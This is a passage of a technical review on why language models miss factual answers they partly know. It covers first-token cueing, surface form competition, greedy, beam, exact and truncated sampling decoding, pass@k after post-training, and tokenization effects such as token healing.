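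This overlap makes it more likely that the model had the facts, but guessing could also explain it. Sixteen attempts and a first letter both help most on questions with few plausible answers, whether or not the model has the relevant fact. Guessing probably doesn't explain all of it, though. In the Gemma 3 models, 16 sampled answers without reasoning recovered far less than the cue did, while 16 attempts with reasoning recovered slightly more than the cue in all but the smallest model.

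### Swapping the cues between questions

Sok and colleagues' best test of the objection compares supplying the correct first token with supplying a wrong one that should be equally informative. They used only questions for which the correct first token was not among the model's candidates, and paired questions from the same dataset whose answers were of the same type, such as person, location or date. Each question received its own correct first token in one run and its partner's in another. For example, a question about an Olympic host city might get "P" for Paris in one run and "L" for London in the other.

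Every token serves as the right cue for one question and the wrong cue for another. This cancels out the effect of tokens that tend to have the same continuation whatever the question, such as "Leon", which tends to lead to "Leonardo". The main results also include only cases where the model had beforehand given both cues probabilities within a factor of e (about 2.7) of each other.

Both cues changed the model's answer on most questions, and at similar rates. They differed in how confidently the model continued, which Sok and colleagues measured by the average entropy of the continuation. The second column of the table shows how often entropy was lower after the right cue, where chance is 50 percent. The other columns show the percentage of answers that exactly matched an accepted one with no cue, with the cue that led to the more confident continuation, and with the right cue.

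| Model | Right start more confident (%) | No cue | More confident cue | Right cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 66.7 | 15.3 | 25.3 | 30.1 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 65.0 | 26.9 | 29.5 | 35.7 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 64.2 | 11.6 | 25.3 | 31.1 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 60.0 | 14.7 | 25.8 | 34.2 |

If the cue only narrowed the choice of answers, confidence should have been about equal for the right and wrong starts. The preference for the right start is therefore evidence, though modest, that the models have some knowledge of the answer even when they had given that start almost no chance. If a model recognizes the right start in a share s of the questions and is equally likely to favor either start in the rest, it favors the right start in s + (1 − s)/2 of all the questions. A result of 66.7 percent gives s = 0.33, and 60 percent gives s = 0.20. On this simple reading, the models recognize the right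 start in a fifth to a third of these difficult cases.

Even that share could include partial knowledge. After a question about a Russian novel, a model could give the start of "Dostoevsky" a higher probability than the start of "Hemingway" without representing who wrote the book, and both names count as the same answer type. Matching the starts by prior probability removes some of this advantage. Using narrower answer types lowered the preference only slightly in Llama-3.1-8B.

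### Why a search without the gold answer fails

A model that can often recognize the right start to an answer might find it by trying many. For each question, Sok and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B complete 36 answers, using the most probable first token that began with each letter or digit. At least one completion exactly matched an accepted answer for 64.2 percent of the questions, compared with 50.0 percent for greedy decoding. But choosing the completion with the highest total probability raised accuracy to only 52.2 percent, and leaving out the first token's probability lowered it to 45.7 percent.

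When the model's own first character was wrong, the right character led to a more confident continuation than the median of the other 35 characters in 82.7 percent of questions. It led to a more confident continuation than the model's own character in only 39.9 percent.

When the start of each answer is already written, the wrong answer has the more confident continuation more often than the right one does. This counts against the idea that the output layer merely blocks the first token of an answer the model otherwise favors, because the right answer should then usually have the more confident continuation. Continuation entropy is a rough measure of confidence, since it also depends on how predictable a name's spelling is, but the result suggests a problem that starts before the output layer.

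### When several spellings share the probability

The right answer can also lose at the first token because its probability is spread over several surface forms. In the invented city model, "New" and "NYC" had a combined probability of 0.51, but "Chicago" won with 0.44. If the starts of the right answer have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, and the wrong token has q, greedy decoding makes this mistake whenever

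max pᵢ < q < Σ pᵢ

Yeom and colleagues give an example from a model's real output. The right answer was Saint Basil's Cathedral, which has other accepted names. The model gave "Saint" a probability of 0.244, "C" 0.131 and "St" 0.115. Together with some rarer forms, these starts of accepted names had a total probability of 0.501. Greedy decoding chose "Mos", the start of "Moscow", because its probability of 0.312 was the highest of any single token.

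The idea comes from multiple-choice tests. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) discusses a question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water. The only sensible option is "Whirlpool bath", but a language model also gives probability to "Bathtub", which isn't on the list, so the wrong option "Puddle" could score higher than "Whirlpool bath". This is less of a problem in free writing, where "Bathtub" would be a right answer.

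Their remedy divides the probability of each option after the question by its probability after a neutral phrase such as "the answer is:". Suppose "Whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.0001 after the question and 0.000001 after the neutral phrase, while "Puddle" has 0.001 and 0.0005. "Puddle" is ten times as probable after the question, but the question made "Whirlpool bath" 100 times as likely and "Puddle" only twice as likely, so "Whirlpool bath" gets the higher corrected score. With the largest GPT-3 model, this raised accuracy from 61.0 to 66.7 percent on CommonsenseQA and from 33.2 to 58.0 percent on OpenBookQA, but lowered it from 73.5 to 63.3 percent on the easier ARC science questions. The division helps any rare wording, whether or not a synonym has taken some of its probability, so these gains don't measure the competition between synonyms.

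*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) points out that the competition can't change a multiple-choice result if the total probability of all strings outside the list is less than the gap between the top two options. For example, if the options have probabilities of 0.40, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10, only 0.05 is left for everything else. Even if all of it belonged to synonyms of the second option, that option would reach only 0.35, which is still below 0.40.

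### Splitting explains few errors in large models

Yeom and colleagues measured how often splitting probability among several first tokens matters in free answers. They added up the probability of every token that could begin an accepted answer, and looked for wrong answers where this total was at least 0.2. These made up 16 to 47 percent of all errors in nine instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models, with higher shares in larger models. The threshold is low, because a model with 0.2 on the right answer can still have up to 0.8 on a wrong one.

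In most of these cases, the model chose a first token that could begin an accepted answer and went wrong later. Splitting the right answer's probability among several first tokens could explain only the rest, which were 3 to 10 percent of all errors. The table covers these failures in the four largest models. The third column gives the median ratio of the wrong token's probability to the right answer's total, and the fourth gives the median share of that total belonging to a single token. The last column gives the share of failures corrected when Yeom and colleagues grouped matching forms among the top 50 tokens and chose the most probable group.

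| Model | Failures | Wrong token ÷ right total | Share on one right token | Corrected by grouping (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B Base | 210 | 1.13 | 0.81 | 5.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B Instruct | 170 | 1.45 | 0.99 | 2.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B Base | 119 | 1.11 | 0.76 | 6.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B Instruct | 114 | 1.65 | 1.00 | 1.8 |

Grouping would have corrected about four of the instruction-tuned Llama model's 1,659 errors. A better way of matching forms might correct more. But the median ratio was above 1, which means that in at least half of the failures, the wrong token had more probability than all the right starts combined. Even perfect grouping could therefore correct at most about 5 percent of the model's errors.

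The paper's abstract nevertheless presents the spread over surface forms as the difference between these failures and right answers. Its evidence is that the strongest right token in Qwen3.5-9B averaged 0.26 in the failures and 0.78 in right answers with "matched" support. But the matching only required total support of at least 0.2, and the totals averaged about 0.26 and 0.79. According to an appendix, most of the difference in medium and large instruction-tuned models does come from the total.

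Instruction tuning seems to matter more than splitting. In these first-token failures, the wrong token's average probability rose with model size from 0.31 to 0.57 in the instruction-tuned Qwen models and from 0.33 to 0.49 in the instruction-tuned Llama models, but stayed near 0.30 in the base models. This fits Gekhman and colleagues' suggestion that post-training concentrates probability on a single answer.

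The failures that start correctly are harder to interpret. Yeom and colleagues give the example of a model that writes "George Washington Carver" when the answer is George Washington. Many accepted answers also begin with common tokens such as "Saint", so a matching first token may be a coincidence. Some answers counted as errors may also be correct. Llama-3.1-70B scored only 44.7 percent under string matching on a mixture of TriviaQA and NQ-Open questions. Sok and colleagues used a different prompt and a language model as judge, and found 90.9 percent on TriviaQA and 54.0 percent on NQ-Open. If string matching rejected many correct answers, it would inflate the share of errors in which the model seemed to have the answer.

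### When the first token isn't the answer

The first token has much less influence when it only begins a line of reasoning. Wang and Zhou (2024) decoded greedily from each of the most probable first tokens. According to Sok and colleagues' summary, this uncovered reasoning paths that ordinary greedy decoding misses.

Kim and No (2026), in *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration*, forced Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to begin its solutions to school mathematics problems with tokens of different probability ranks. The top-ranked token had an average probability of 0.653, and the twentieth had 0.000013, but accuracy fell only from 87.69 percent with the first to 85.41 percent with the twentieth. These tokens are mostly words such as "First", "Let" and "To", which leave the solution free to reach any answer. The first token is therefore decisive in short answers because it picks the answer,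 as "Chicago" does, and not because it comes first.

Kim and No also found that different openings led to different lines of reasoning, even after they removed the first token from the comparison. They used this finding to vary the solutions a model tries during reinforcement learning, where a program checks each final answer. Spreading the attempts evenly over several likely first tokens improved results in most of their tests.

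Multiple-choice tests are often scored by comparing the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" as the first token, instead of reading the model's written reply. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways this can go wrong. The model may be about to write a sentence such as "I believe the answer is A", so its most probable first token isn't an option letter. Or it may give "A" a high probability as an ordinary word, as in "A possible answer could be C".

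When each reply began with "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:" and the answer letters were measured after that phrase, average accuracy rose in all eight models, by 1.8 to 25.9 points. Gemma-2-9B's accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, rose from 33.9 to 72.1 percent. The phrase contains no information about any question, so most of the model's apparent errors on that test came from reading its answer at the wrong position.

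## Comparisons of greedy, beam and sampled decoding

Sok and colleagues could supply the right first token because they had the answer key. A decoding rule can use only the model's probabilities. It can search further ahead than greedy decoding does, or sample many answers, which may include the right one.

### Searching for the most probable text

Greedy decoding commits to the most probable token at each step and never goes back. Suppose that start A has a probability of 0.5, start B has 0.4 and all other starts share the remaining 0.1. The best continuation of A has a probability of 0.4 and the best continuation of B has 0.9. The complete answers then have these probabilities:

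P(answer from A) = 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20

P(answer from B) = 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36

Greedy decoding starts with A, and no answer that starts with A has a probability above 0.20. If the right answer begins with B, the model gets the question wrong even though it gives the right answer nearly twice the probability of the one it writes. But if the right answer begins with A, greedy decoding gets it right, and a search that found the more probable answer would get it wrong.

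In the version of beam search that Stahlberg and Byrne set out for translation, a search of width n works as follows.

1. Begin with the empty text.
2. Extend every unfinished text by every token in the vocabulary, and multiply its probability by that of the new token.
3. Keep the n most probable texts, finished or not.
4. Stop if the most probable one is finished. Otherwise go back to step 2.

With n = 2, the search keeps both A and B after the first step and returns the answer from B. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a width of 2 to 5 as usually sufficient for language models. A narrow beam can still drop the best answer early. Suppose three starts have probabilities of 0.30, 0.28 and 0.22, and their best continuations have probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.95. The third start leads to by far the most probable answer, but a beam of two discards it at the first step.

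Exact search always finds the most probable text. Stahlberg and Byrne's method works because adding a token can only lower a text's probability. The search starts with the probability of an answer found by beam search. It then follows continuations one at a time, each to its end unless its probability falls below that of the best complete answer so far. In the example, once the search has the answer with probability 0.36, it can skip everything that follows the starts that share a probability of 0.1.

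This search is slow for long translations but should be quick for short factual answers. The probabilities of different partial texts of the same length add up to at most 1, so at most two of them can exceed 0.36. Length normalization makes this shortcut invalid because a very likely extra token can raise a normalized score, so Stahlberg and Byrne use a separate limit for each length in that case.

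### Drawing at random

In sampling, the temperature setting divides every logit by a number T before softmax:

p(v) = exp(z(v)/T) / Σ exp(z(u)/T)

In the invented city model, "Chicago", "New", "NYC" and "Boston" have probabilities of 0.44, 0.36, 0.15 and 0.05 at temperature T = 1. These become 0.56, 0.37, 0.06 and 0.01 at T = 0.5, and 0.36, 0.32, 0.21 and 0.12 at T = 2, with the order unchanged. As T approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding and makes the same mistakes. In the example with A and B, lowering T from 1 to 0.5 reduces the odds of B against A from 4:5 to 16:25, although B leads to the more probable answer.

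The common truncation rules differ in which tokens they keep before rescaling the rest.

- Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens.
- Top-p keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.
- Min-p keeps every token with at least a fixed fraction of the top token's probability.

*Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (La Rosa, 2026) takes typical settings of k = 40, p = 0.95 and a fraction of 0.05 from earlier papers on the three rules.

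Top-k, top-p and min-p sampling can each remove a right answer. Suppose that the five most probable first tokens have probabilities of 0.62, 0.20, 0.09, 0.05 and 0.03, and that only the fifth begins the right answer. Top-p with p = 0.95 removes the fifth token because the first four add up to 0.96. Min-p with a threshold of 0.05 also removes it, because it requires a probability of at least 0.05 × 0.62 = 0.031. Top-k with k = 40 keeps it. If the rest of the right answer has a probability of 0.95 after that token, the complete answer has a probability of 0.0285 and a 94 percent chance of appearing at least once in 100 untruncated draws. With top-p or min-p at these settings, it would never appear.

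For top-p and min-p, the result also depends on whether temperature comes before or after truncation. At T = 1.3, the fifth token's probability rises from 5 to 10 percent of the top token's. Min-p with a threshold between those values keeps the token only if temperature comes first.

### What repeated draws can show

If a complete answer has probability P, the chance that it appears at least once in n independent draws is 1 − (1 − P)ⁿ.

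| Probability of the answer | Chance in 100 draws | Chance in 1,000 draws | Draws for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 95% | nearly 100% | 99 |
| 0.003 | 26% | 95% | about 1,000 |
| 0.0005 | 5% | 39% | about 6,000 |
| 0.000001 | 0.01% | 0.1% | about 3 million |

The second row can also be used to limit how probable an unseen answer is. An answer with a probability of 0.003 is absent from 1,000 draws only 5 percent of the time, so if an answer never appears, its probability is below roughly 0.003 with 95 percent confidence. The probability may still be above zero, since an answer with a probability of 0.0005 is more likely to be absent than present. The limit doesn't hold for truncated draws, because truncation can remove an answer with a probability ten times this limit, as top-p did above.

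The same arithmetic gives an estimate of how many factual errors exact search could fix. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman and colleagues gained only 1.1 points over greedy decoding by choosing the most probable of 1,000 sampled answers. An answer with a probability of 0.005 or more has at least a 99 percent chance of appearing in 1,000 draws, so the samples should include the model's most probable answer unless even that answer is very unlikely. Exact search would then choose the same answer. It would have helped very little on those questions, because the model usually gave the highest probability to a wrong answer.

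### Why better search made translations worse

Translation researchers learned earlier that the most probable text can be a bad choice. Stahlberg and Byrne used exact search to find a model's most probable German translations of 2,169 English sentences. BLEU measures how much a translation overlaps with a human one.

| Search | BLEU | Search errors (%) | Empty translations (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
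| Greedy | 29.3 | 73.6 | 0 |
| Beam of 10 | 30.3 | 57.7 | 0 |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0 | 51.8 |

The model assigned its highest probability to an empty translation for more than half the sentences. Beam search with a beam size of 10 gave good translations only because it failed to find the empty ones. Even with a beam size of 100, it missed the most probable translation for 53.6 percent of sentences.

Length accounts for much of the bias toward empty translations. A translation of 30 tokens with an average probability of 0.85 each has a total probability of about 0.008, so an empty translation is more probable if the end marker has a probability of 0.01 at the first position. For sentences longer than 40 tokens, the empty translation was nearly always the most probable. When a minimum length was required, the search tended to return translations close to that minimum. With length normalization,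 exact search produced translations of about the right length, but it scored 36.4 BLEU on the subset of sentences tested, against 37.0 for plain beam search with a beam of 10. A larger and better model still gave the empty translation the highest probability for 25.8 percent of sentences.

In *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, Eikema and Aziz (2020) argued that these failures are due more to the search for a single most probable text than to the models. They drew 1,000 translations per sentence from models translating between English and German, Nepali or Sinhala. On text like the training data, the different translations drawn for a sentence together accounted for 16 to 58 percent of the total probability on average. On the Nepali and Sinhala test texts, which came from other sources, they accounted for less than 1 percent, and the beam search translation was among the draws for only 5 to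 8 percent of sentences.

The empty translation was rare too. Depending on the language pair, it appeared in the 1,000 draws for 3 to 33 percent of test sentences, and usually only once for each of those sentences. The most probable text can therefore still be very unlikely, just as the most common surname in a country can belong to few of its people. Eikema and Aziz call this the inadequacy of the mode, where the mode is the most probable text.

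They proposed choosing the draw that most resembles the others, a method known as minimum Bayes risk decoding. For each candidate a, it computes the average similarity u to all S draws and returns the candidate with the highest value:

score(a) = (1/S) Σ u(a, yₛ)

An empty translation resembles almost none of the other draws, so it scores badly. With 30 draws per sentence, this method averaged 28.8 on the test texts on METEOR, another measure of overlap with human translations, while beam search averaged 28.6. The method averaged higher than beam search for Nepali and Sinhala, but clearly lower for German, with 34.4 against 37.1.

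The method is easy to apply to short answers. If u is 1 when two strings give the same answer and 0 otherwise, a candidate's score is the share of samples that give the same answer as the candidate, whatever their wording. With enough samples, the method would therefore correct errors that occur because the right answer's probability is split among several wordings, though Yeom and colleagues' results suggest that large models make few such errors.

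*Making the Most of your Model* (2024) agrees with Eikema and Aziz that the most probable text is a poor choice for translation, but also examines what makes bad texts the most probable. That question matters more for factual answers. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 as the maker of the Volvo B58, so the wrong answer was both its most probable one and the one it would usually write.

### Comparisons with current models

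Few recent studies include beam search. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that it has largely fallen out of use in conversational systems, partly because it performs poorly at open-ended text generation. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to compare greedy decoding, beam search and truncated sampling on the same closed-book factual questions with current models. The available studies each make only part of this comparison.

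The most relevant comparison is between temperatures 0 and 1, in *Blind Men and the Elephant*. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,094 questions about obscure facts on which published sources disagree. One is about Mother Teresa's birth date, which some sources give as August 26, 1910, and others as August 27. A model's complete recall is the percentage of questions for which it gives every documented answer and no wrong one. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 changed complete recall by at most 0.46 percentage points, or about five questions, in the four models tested at both settings. The models had plenty of room to improve, since even the best of the 32, Kimi-K3, reached only 52.4 percent. However, the overall change would also be small if many questions went from wrong to right and about as many went from right to wrong.

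La Rosa's comparison covers more decoding rules, but it tests models on school mathematics (GSM8K) and ten-option questions (MMLU-Pro), which depend on reasoning as well as recall. Thirteen open models with 1.7 to 12 billion parameters answered 50 questions from each test. When the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3, six lost 17 to 38 points on MMLU-Pro, while the others lost at most 10. The six lost points because more of their replies ran on to the length limit or ended without an answer, not because they gave more wrong answers. A labeling model judged every sampled reply without an answer from Llama-3.1-8B at temperature 1.3 to be degenerate text.

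Truncation restored most of the lost accuracy. In the four affected models on which La Rosa tried it, the best rule for each test brought accuracy back to within six points of its level at a temperature of 0.7. But in six models that had held their accuracy, no truncation rule beat plain sampling by more than 3.3 points at temperatures of 0.7 or 1.0, the range where most default settings lie. With only 50 questions per test, La Rosa can't exclude a gain of up to 9 points. The MMLU-Pro questions in the main test were also all about business.

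Two other comparisons show similarly small differences on different tasks. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) tested questions about documents in the prompt, in 90 combinations of model, prompt length and hardware. A temperature of zero gave the best overall accuracy in 60 percent of them, but with prompts of about 32,000 tokens, the best and worst temperatures typically differed by only 2 points. *Revisiting Greedy Decoding for Visual Question Answering* (2026) is one of the few comparisons to include beam search. On a test of invented details in answers about images, Qwen2.5-VL-3B averaged 3.64 with greedy decoding and 3.54 with beam search, with a hallucination rate of 34 percent for both. Two truncation rules did no better than greedy decoding, with scores of 3.36 and 3.57 and hallucination rates of 35 and 38 percent.

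*Consistency Is the Key* (2025) tests a method for detecting hallucinations on factual questions, which has a model restate facts from an earlier response and looks for inconsistencies. A beam of five detected hallucinations better than greedy decoding in most settings, but this doesn't show that beam search gives more right answers.

So the choice of decoding rule seems to have little effect on accuracy on a single attempt, unless the temperature is high enough to make the text incoherent. Wider searches also produced small gains in *Inside-Out* and in Sok and colleagues' experiments.

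### Truncation as a repair for the output layer

Truncation may also correct errors that the output layer introduces. In *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Finlayson and colleagues explain why truncation works. They assume that the model never underestimates a token's true probability by more than a certain factor.

For example, suppose that every token gets at least 95 percent of its true probability. If some token can't occur in this context, the true probabilities of all the others add up to 1, so the model gives the others at least 0.95 in total. That leaves at most 0.05 for the impossible token, and a cutoff just above 0.05 removes every impossible token. In general, if the model underestimates log-probabilities by at most δ, it overestimates probabilities by at most

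τ = 1 − exp(−δ)

and truncation at or above τ is safe in this sense. But it isn't safe for right answers. A cutoff of 0.05 also removes a right first token with a probability of 0.03, whose true probability may be well above zero.

Finlayson and colleagues use the unembedding matrix to rescue some of these tokens. If training has found the best hidden state for a context, the model's average unembedding vector equals the true one, even when the individual probabilities are wrong. To test token i, their method looks for an alternative distribution q in which i is impossible:

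q(i) = 0

Σ q(v) = 1, with 0 ≤ q(v) ≤ exp(δ) p(v) for every v

Σ q(v) w(v) = Σ p(v) w(v)

If no such q exists, token i must have nonzero true probability, and the method keeps it even if p(i) is small. If such a q exists, the method rejects the token and draws again. The conditions are linear, so linear programming can determine whether such a q exists. Grivas and colleagues also used linear programming to search for unargmaxable tokens.

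The paper gives an example with D = 1 and three tokens. No true probability may be more than 1.9 times the model's.

| Token | Unembedding value | Model probability | Highest possible true probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.32 |

The average unembedding value is about 0.585. If token 1 were impossible, probabilities of 0.70 and 0.30 for tokens 2 and 3 would give the same average and stay within the limits, so the method rejects token 1. If token 3 were impossible, token 1 would need a probability of 0.78, which is above its limit. Without token 2, the average couldn't exceed 0.55. The method therefore keeps tokens 2 and 3, although token 1 is almost twice as probable as token 3. The corresponding plain cutoff, at 0.47, would keep only token 2. Token 1 may still be possible, but the evidence doesn't establish that it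 is.

Solving the full problem took over a minute, even with commercial software. Finlayson and colleagues shortened this to about a second by replacing the D conditions on the average vector with about 20 that capture most of the matrix. They also skip the program for tokens with probability above τ, which are always safe to accept. If the program runs for one draw in ten, which they call typical, it adds about 0.1 seconds per token, so a 300-token reply would still take 30 seconds longer.

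Tests of the method used open-ended text that four sizes of GPT-2 generated from 5,000 web page openings. MAUVE measures how closely a collection of generated texts resembles human writing, with 100 as the best score. The table compares eta sampling, a truncation rule that adjusts its cutoff to the entropy of the next-token distribution, with its basis-aware version at a strict setting close to greedy decoding.

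| GPT-2 size | Eta sampling | Basis-aware version |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| Medium | 90.4 | 92.2 |
| Large | 86.0 | 88.4 |
| XL | 87.1 | 89.6 |

When each rule used its best setting for ordinary text, no method did best at every model size. At the strict setting, human judges preferred the basis-aware text in 48 percent of pairs and the other text in 47 percent. Restoring more of the conditions on the average vector raised the MAUVE score further. Finlayson and colleagues take this increase as direct evidence that correcting for the softmax bottleneck reduces errors. The comparison supports them because every setting rejected the same share of human text.

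The paper doesn't test factual questions, and its method could help only a little with them. The method rules out some tokens but doesn't much raise the probability of those it keeps, so a right first token with a probability of 0.03 would still come up in only about 3 percent of draws. Greedy decoding would gain nothing directly, because the method tests tokens after the model has drawn them and doesn't try to rank the right one first. GPT-2 is also small by current standards, with a width D of at most 1,600.

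### Does post-training put answers out of reach?

Gekhman and colleagues suggested that post-training may leave right answers with almost no probability. Researchers study this with pass@k, the share of questions for which at least one of k sampled answers is right. If c of n sampled answers to a question are correct, the usual estimate for that question is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 3 correct answers in 100, pass@1 is 3 percent and pass@10 is 27 percent.

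Training can improve a model's pass@1 while lowering its pass@k at high k. Suppose a base model assigns the right answer a probability of 0.02 on every question. Its pass@1 is 2 percent and its pass@200 is 98 percent. If training raises the probability to 0.9 on 40 percent of the questions and lowers it to 0.0001 on the rest, pass@1 rises to 36 percent and pass@200 falls to 41 percent.

Yue and colleagues (2025) found a milder form of this pattern in reinforcement learning where a program checks the answers. *What pass@k Cannot Measure* (2026) summarizes their results: the trained models did better than their base models with few samples, but the base models overtook them once the number of samples, k, reached the tens or hundreds. This held for six training algorithms. Raising the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's narrowed the gap but didn't close it,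 so low temperature doesn't fully explain the lost answers.

A model can also succeed at high k by guessing. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) warns that many samples can produce right answers by chance when there are few possible answers. A model that guesses evenly among 50 plausible names has an 87 percent chance of naming the right one at least once in 100 samples. Part of a base model's lead at high k could therefore come from its more varied guesses.

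Other results suggest that the effect depends on the training. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to unfinished base models and raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on school mathematics, whereas reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning mainly concentrated probability on answers that were already likely. In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning in OLMo 2 models. They concluded that reinforcement learning built new reasoning ability in the smaller models, but that its advantage in the larger ones was needing fewer samples. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) cites work in which sampling from a sharpened version of the base model's distribution matched or beat reinforcement learning, which fits the view that training mostly reweights existing answers.

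Nearly all of this evidence comes from mathematics and similar tasks, where a model can reach an answer in many ways. For facts, *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning can teach models to recall more on TriviaQA and Natural Questions, so post-training doesn't have to make facts harder to recall. Before this training, the models weren't using their reasoning as well as they could, since adding an instruction to think step by step raised GPT-OSS-20B's recall by 1.1 and 1.3 points on the two sets. A direct test of Gekhman and colleagues' suggestion would sample 1,000 answers without truncation from a model before and after post-training and compare how often a right one appears.

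### Answers that sampling rarely reaches

Beam search can recover a right answer only if the model gives it a higher probability than the answer greedy decoding produces. Repeated sampling can also find less probable answers, but then something other than the model's probabilities has to pick out the right one. Neither method helps with an answer like "Volvo Buses", which has a probability of one in a billion and would take about three billion samples to have a 95 percent chance of appearing once.

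Changing the context can make some of these answers obtainable by sampling. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini-2.5-Flash, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Qwen3-32B with reasoning switched on and off, sampling up to 100 answers to each of 1,000 questions from each of two sets of short factual questions. They measured pass@k, the share of questions with at least one correct answer among k samples. The advantage from reasoning persisted and often widened as k grew, and in some cases, such as Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified, reasoning nearly doubled pass@k. If reasoning only made fairly likely answers more likely, its advantage should have shrunk, because repeated sampling would find the same answers without it.

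A hundred draws aren't enough to show that the remaining answers are unreachable, since an answer with a probability of 0.003 would still be missing about three times in four. Longer replies also give a model more chances to list candidates and guess, but guessing is unlikely to explain the whole gain. Accuracy also rose when the researchers replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. On a single attempt, it went from 20.6 percent without reasoning to 26.2 percent on SimpleQA-Verified, and from 45.7 to 55.4 percent on EntityQuestions. The filler contained no facts or candidate answers, but it gave the network more positions at which to compute before the answer began, while the output layer's weights stayed the same.

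## Tests of how tokenization changes which answers are produced

Every decoding rule chooses tokens from a list that developers fix before training the model. How the tokenizer splits a text can therefore affect how easily the model writes it. Some effects of tokenization change the answer a reader sees, while others only distort a researcher's estimate of an answer's probability.

### One string, many token sequences

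Most current models use byte-pair encoding (BPE). The tokenizer first splits a text into chunks, usually words with the preceding space attached. It breaks each chunk into bytes, the units in which computers store text. A plain English letter takes one byte and a Chinese character usually three. It then joins neighboring pieces by applying a fixed list of merges in order. Developers build this list by repeatedly merging the most frequent adjacent pair in a collection of text, so common strings end up as single tokens.

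Suppose the list contains the merges N + Y → NY and NY + C → NYC. The tokenizer then turns "NYC" into one token. The smaller pieces remain in the vocabulary, so a model could also write the string as two tokens, NY and C, or as three, N, Y and C. The single token is the canonical tokenization. Turning either of the other sequences back into text and tokenizing it again produces the single token NYC.

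The number of token sequences that spell a string grows exponentially with the string's length. Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues (2024), in *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters*, count 78 ways to spell "Hello, world" with GPT-2's vocabulary. Training normally uses only the canonical one.

### Prompts that end inside a token

A prompt can stop partway through what would normally be a single token. The tokenizer then encodes the end of the prompt with other tokens, and the model continues from a sequence that rarely or never appeared in its training data.

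Vieira and colleagues gave GPT-2 the beginning of a proverb, "In the kingdom of the blind, the". The token " one", which includes a leading space, had a probability of 0.98, and greedy decoding completed the proverb with "one-eyed man is king". When they added a space to the end of the prompt, the correct next token became "one" without a leading space, which had a probability of 0.0000005. GPT-2 wrote "ills of the world are seen" instead.

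Prompts that end partway through a word cause the same problem. In *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time*, Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2025) report that OLMo2-1B gives " world" a probability of 0.03 after "Hello". After "Hello wor", it gives "ld" a probability of only 0.0005, although the prompt already contains the first three letters of "world".

The model has learned the word "world", but in its training text "world" after a space was always one token, so " wor" on its own was a sign that the next letters were not "ld". Phan, Havasi and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Mitigating Tokenization Bias in Language Models*, use a toy language to show that more training can't remove this effect. The language has two letters, A and B, and three tokens, AA, A and B. The tokenizer always takes the longest match, so the token A can only come before a B. If another A followed,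 the tokenizer would have combined the two into AA. If A and B are equally likely to follow any letter A, the correct probability of B after that letter is 0.5, but a perfectly trained model gives B a probability of 1 after the token A. The model already predicts the next token correctly, so a less restrictive output layer wouldn't fix its error about the next letter.

An ordinary English question rarely causes this problem. English tokens seldom extend past the end of a word, so a prompt that ends with a complete word and no trailing space is usually safe. Chat templates also put special marker tokens before the reply, so the reply starts at a token boundary. Sok and colleagues avoided the problem in their cueing experiments by supplying a whole token from the right answer. Supplying only the letter "P" for "Paris" could have made the right continuation less likely.

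In some languages, text that ends with a complete word can still end partway through a token. *Are you going to finish that?* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) checked seven tokenizers and found that 14 to 25 percent of word boundaries in Chinese text fell inside a token. For boundaries between the parts of German compound words, the share was 3 to 38 percent. For example, "Eigelb" (egg yolk) consists of "Ei" and "gelb", but one tokenizer splits it into "E", "igel" and "b". In program code, at least half of the boundaries after punctuation marks fell inside a token for six of the seven tokenizers.

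Xu and colleagues then asked models to copy a sentence from the prompt and supplied the first part of the copy, which ended at a complete word or punctuation mark but in the middle of a token. Accuracy was 60 to 95 percent lower than when the supplied text stopped at the previous token boundary. In Chinese, the probability of the right next token fell by a factor of about 10,000. Larger models did no better and were often worse, perhaps because they learn more precisely which token sequences never occur.

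The right answer was in the prompt, so missing knowledge can't explain these failures. The model does fail to write an answer it has, but only when the prompt ends in the wrong place.

### Moving back to a safe boundary

Token healing is a simple repair. As Vieira and colleagues describe it, the method has four steps.

1. Tokenize the prompt.
2. Remove its last token.
3. Choose the next token from those that begin with the removed text.
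4. Continue as usual.

For the proverb, the method removes the final space and considers only tokens that start with a space. The most probable of these is " one", so GPT-2 completes the proverb correctly.

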